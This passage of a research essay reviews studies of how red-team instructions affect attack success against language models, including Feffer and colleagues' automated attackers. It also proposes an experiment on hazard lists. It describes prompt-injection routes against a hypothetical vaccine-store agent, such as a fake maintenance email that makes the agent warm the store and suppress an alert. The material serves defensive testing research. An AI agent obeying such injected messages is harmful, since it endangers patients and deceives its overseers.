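| Examples: with, without | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| Definition of the harm: with, without | 15.1%, 18.7% |

All four features had statistically significant effects. The evidence was strongest for length, and the effect of definitions was barely significant (p = 0.042). Feffer and colleagues suggest that a short instruction leaves the attacker free to use its existing knowledge and a long one gives it useful material, while a medium one restricts it without helping much. They also suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, whereas a formal definition may trigger its safety training.

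The result for detail looks less general when split by kind of harm. The table also shows what the instruction named at each level.

| Harm | Broad | Middle | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Loss of autonomy: 19.2% | Copyright loss: 18.9% | Copying a passage from a particular novel: 15.3% |
| Physical | Physical harm: 14.6% | Loss of life: 13.1% | Instructions for making the poison ricin: 12.5% |
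| Psychological | Psychological harm: 20.7% | Self-harm: 16.0% | A particular request about self-injury: 22.7% |

The researchers point out that narrow instructions beat middle ones only for psychological harm. Each narrow instruction also named just one example, so the advantage of very specific goals comes from a single request about self-injury. Results were just as uneven across the 15 combinations of target model and kind of harm. The middle level did worst in seven, including all five for psychological harm, and best in another five. The level of detail clearly affects success, but these results don't support a general rule that testers should avoid the middle level.

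The result for examples is more consistent. Attacks from instructions with examples succeeded more often in 13 of the 15 combinations. But only two of the five original texts, Anthropic's and the AI Security Institute's, had examples, and something else about those two may have helped.

The effect of definitions is harder to judge because the model that rewrote the instructions always received a definition of the new harm, even when the original text had none. For example, the researchers classed Anthropic's text as having no definition, but a rewritten version of it printed in the paper defines copyright loss. The lower success rate may therefore have more to do with how Meta and the AI Security Institute wrote their instructions than with the definitions themselves.

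### How much the instructions matter

In the mixed model, a typical difference between two target models multiplied the odds of success by 1.31, which would raise a 17% success rate to about 21%. A typical difference between two kinds of harm in the instructions multiplied them by 1.24, which would raise the same rate to about 20%. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the choice of harm matters nearly as much as the choice of model.

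The five open models were about equally easy to attack. The researchers repeated the attacks on a commercial frontier model, which they are not naming until publication. Adding this sixth target raised the typical difference between targets from a factor of 1.31 to about 5.7. For a company deciding how to protect patients, the choice of model would then matter much more than the wording of the tests.

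The effects on individual attacks were also small. The four features together explained about 6% of the variation in whether an attack succeeded, and adding the harm, the original text and the target raised this to about 10%. Most of the rest probably depends on the prompt the attacker wrote.

The effects were in the same direction against the frontier model, though attacks on it succeeded less often. When the researchers analyzed that model alone, instruction length no longer had a detectable effect. They also had a frontier model rewrite the instructions and write the attacks. This raised success rates overall, and detail and length again had significant effects.

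Examples and definitions did not pass the same test with the stronger attacker (p = 0.083 and p = 0.182) until the researchers removed the term for the original text. They removed it because each original text either has examples or doesn't, which makes the two effects hard to separate. But without that term, the analysis treats thousands of attacks as separate evidence about examples when they come from only five texts. The direction of the effect of examples is believable, but its size could easily change with another five texts.

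### Hazard rows and attack routes as instructions

The vaccine store's goals correspond roughly to the study's levels. An FHA row in effect defines a harm, and an attack route is a very specific goal.

| Level | In the study | For the vaccine store |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | Physical harm | Make the agent endanger patients |
| Middle | Loss of life | Warm the store for an hour without the pharmacist knowing |
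| Narrow | Instructions for making ricin | Do this with one email about a maintenance visit |

These results don't carry over easily to the vaccine store. Taken literally, the results for physical harm would favor the broad instruction, and the results for definitions would count against pasting in the FHA row. The drop for physical harm was steepest for GLM-5.2, the largest open target, from 13.9% with the broad instruction to 5.3% with the narrow one. The researchers attribute this to safety training, which teaches models to refuse questions about ricin. Developers are much less likely to have taught a model to refuse an ordinary-looking notice about servicing a cooler, so a narrow goal for the vaccine store might cause a smaller drop.

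The other explanation for the drop applies more directly to the store. Feffer and colleagues argue that, for harm to autonomy, narrowing the target left the attacker with less room to search. A tester who has read that the route is a maintenance notice may write thirty maintenance notices when a fake delivery schedule would have worked much sooner.

The study also tested for harmful text rather than a hazard. Its attackers tried to get a chat model to write such text, while the store's testers try to get an agent to change a temperature and hold back an alert. The study's judge only had to read a reply, not check whether a cold room had warmed up.

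Rewriting an instruction takes much less work than building a better attacker, so a red team can try several versions. It could give some testers only the root of the attack tree, some the full route, and some a route with an example of a message that has worked elsewhere. If the example raises the success rate because testers copy it, as the researchers suspect, most of the extra successes will be new instances of a known attack. That might suit a team that needs to show managers that a weakness is real, but a team looking for unforeseen routes should probably leave the example out of its first round.

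Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing the testers' instructions with the results, because nobody can interpret a success rate without them. For hazard-based testing, this means printing the test goal as the testers received it. If the testers fail to warm the store, the goal's wording may be one reason, so the developers should not conclude from a test of one wording that the store is safe.

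### Successes counted, harms not counted

The experiment measured how often attacks worked, not how many different harms they revealed. A method with a higher success rate can produce fewer distinct findings, as happened with one of ASPIRE's two searchers.

It also didn't track whether the attacker found harms that the instruction hadn't named. Some of the paper's sample prompts, which the attacker wrote from an instruction about copying a novel, asked how to make illegal drugs. Others, such as a request for a coffee shop's logo, had no obvious connection to any harm. The judge apparently compared each reply with the attacker's own prompt, not with the harm in the instruction, so a successful request about drugs would have counted as a success for the copyright instruction.

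These stray attacks are the most interesting part of the data for learning which harms a hazard list leads testers to miss. The researchers offer the full set of attacks and replies to other researchers and safety teams on request. Someone could label each successful attack by the harm it caused, then count how many kinds of harm appeared under broad, middle and narrow instructions, and how many of them the instruction hadn't mentioned. This would be much cheaper than a new experiment, but it would still cover chat replies, not agents.

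Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage is largely a design decision, and that an exercise can't rule out harms that its instructions didn't ask testers to look for. This seems right, but their data support it only indirectly, through the differences in success between kinds of harm.

### People with attack trees and people with misuse cases

Experiments with people have come closer to measuring discovery, because participants had to list threats. Several compared attack trees with misuse cases, which are short descriptions of how someone could use a system to do harm. Software designers draw misuse cases next to ordinary use cases, such as "the pharmacist checks the temperature", so misuse cases start from what people do with the system, while attack trees start from an attacker's aim.

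Opdahl and Sindre reported in 2009 that students found more threats with attack trees than with misuse cases. In *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* (2014), Karpati, Redda and colleagues gave practitioners similar tasks at their own workplace. Attack trees again tended to produce more threats, but misuse cases tended to produce threats from earlier stages of a system's development. The researchers therefore recommend using both methods.

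The advantage of attack trees is less certain than later summaries suggest. *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* (2025) cites both studies as showing that attack trees allowed better analysis. But *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) notes that the difference among the practitioners was not statistically significant. The student result may be more reliable statistically, but students know less about real systems.

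The finding about development stages matters more for red teams than the threat count. The two kinds of guidance led people to different kinds of threat, so a team that used only the method with the higher count would have missed some. Relying only on a hazard list could have the same effect. But both groups in these experiments had guidance, so neither experiment compared an attack tree with no method at all. Participants also identified threats only on paper, and nobody tried them on a working system.

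Meland, Bernsmed and colleagues tested the bow-tie diagram, a method from safety engineering. An analyst puts one dangerous event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, then adds barriers on both sides. Starting from a single event is close to starting from a row of an FHA. Students given this kind of task identified most of the threats and consequences that experts did, and some that the experts had missed. The students concentrated on barriers that prevent the event, while experienced professionals paid more attention to limiting the damage afterwards.

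If the experts' list had been the answer key, all of the students' extra threats would have counted as errors. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) used such an answer key to compare two ways of going through the STRIDE checklist. It measured each team's productivity and the share of its threats that were correct, but not what the team missed, so a team could score perfectly on correctness by reporting three obvious threats and overlooking the rest.

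The format of the guidance may matter less than its content. Mbaka and Tuma cite an experiment by Labunets and colleagues in which tables and diagrams worked equally well for assessing security risks. If that holds for red teams, a company with a good hazard table could give it to testers unchanged and draw attack trees only where it needs to work out combinations of steps.

Older research on creative tasks gives a reason to expect that detailed guidance will make testers' ideas less varied. Feffer and colleagues cite experiments since 1957 in which telling people to be creative helped them produce ideas, though the effect varied with the task and the rest of the instructions. They also cite a 2021 study by Mohanani and colleagues, which found a trade-off between how much information people receive and how varied their ideas are. A detailed hazard list gives testers a lot of information,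 so it could discourage the ideas developers most need.

### An experiment that would settle the question

No published experiment appears to have compared red teams with and without a developer's hazard list and counted the distinct harms each found. The drone war game had only one team on each side, and neither of ASPIRE's searchers worked from a hazard list.

A deciding experiment would need a working agent, such as the vaccine store's, and a hazard list and attack tree that the developers finished before any testing. The organizers would seal copies of both so that nobody could revise them later. They would then match teams by experience and randomly assign the teams in each matched set to four groups:

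| Group | What the team receives |
|---|---|
| Open | A description of the agent and its ordinary work |
| Hazard list | The description and the developers' hazard list |
| List and tree | The description, the hazard list and the attack tree |
| Own list first | The description, then the developers' list after the team has spent an hour writing its own |

Every team would get the same time, tools and access. The organizers should also keep the instructions about equally long, for example by giving the open group more detail about the pharmacy's daily routine. In the study by Feffer and colleagues, length had the strongest statistical effect, so if one team got half a page of instructions and another got four pages, a difference in their results might be due to length rather than to the information about hazards.

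The organizers would also plant some weaknesses in the agent. Some would be on routes in the attack tree, some on routes that lead to listed hazards but are missing from the tree, and some on routes to harms missing from the list, such as the leaked appointment lists. The organizers would then know how much each team missed, which the STRIDE replication did not measure. Mbaka and Tuma use a similar idea for a different task, asking people to judge a list of threats, half of them false, with or without a diagram of the system and advice from a language model. They tried the design on 41 master's students. Planted weaknesses are limited to what the organizers can imagine, so real weaknesses that nobody planted must count too.

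After the tests, judges who don't know which group a finding came from would score it:

1. Reproduce the finding on a fresh copy of the system, and discard it if it doesn't work.
2. Merge it with any other finding that the same repair would stop.
3. Compare it with the sealed list and tree, and label it a new hazard, a new route or a new instance.
4. Grade how severe the harm would be.

Two judges should label every finding independently and report how often they agree, since they may well disagree about whether a finding is a new route or a new instance of a known one. Merging findings that share a repair also takes judgment, but it keeps thirty versions of the same email from counting as thirty discoveries.

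The number of teams is the main obstacle. Suppose teams without the list find two new routes on average and teams with it find three. If the counts vary as rare random events do (a Poisson distribution), the number of teams needed in each group is about:

n = 7.85 × (a + b) / (a − b)²

Here *a* and *b* are the two averages, and the constant gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. For averages of two and three, n is about 40 teams per group. New hazards are rarer. If teams with the list find an average of 0.25 and teams without it find 0.5, n is about 95. Few organizations could recruit that many skilled testers, and a small experiment could easily miss a difference that matters.

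Each team could test two different systems, one with a hazard list and one without, with half the teams starting with the list. Comparing each team's two results would remove much of the effect of differences in skill, so the experiment would need fewer teams. But a team that has used a hazard list may think the same way about the next system. The organizers would have to check whether teams working without a list did differently if they had already used one.

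Automated attackers could provide a large enough sample, since a program can run hundreds of times. But runs of the same model are not equivalent to separate teams, because they share tendencies and probably miss the same things. The organizers would need several different models, plus a smaller group of human teams to check whether the list affects people in the same direction.

The analysis should also compare how many different new routes each group finds in total. Suppose ten teams with the list find three new routes each, but mostly the same ones, for a total of five. Ten teams without it find two each, for a total of twelve. The list would then look better to a company that hires one team and worse to one that hires ten. The same comparison would show whether teams that write their own list first find both more routes per team and more variety across teams. If they do, the developers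 could hold back their list for the first hour while each team writes its own.
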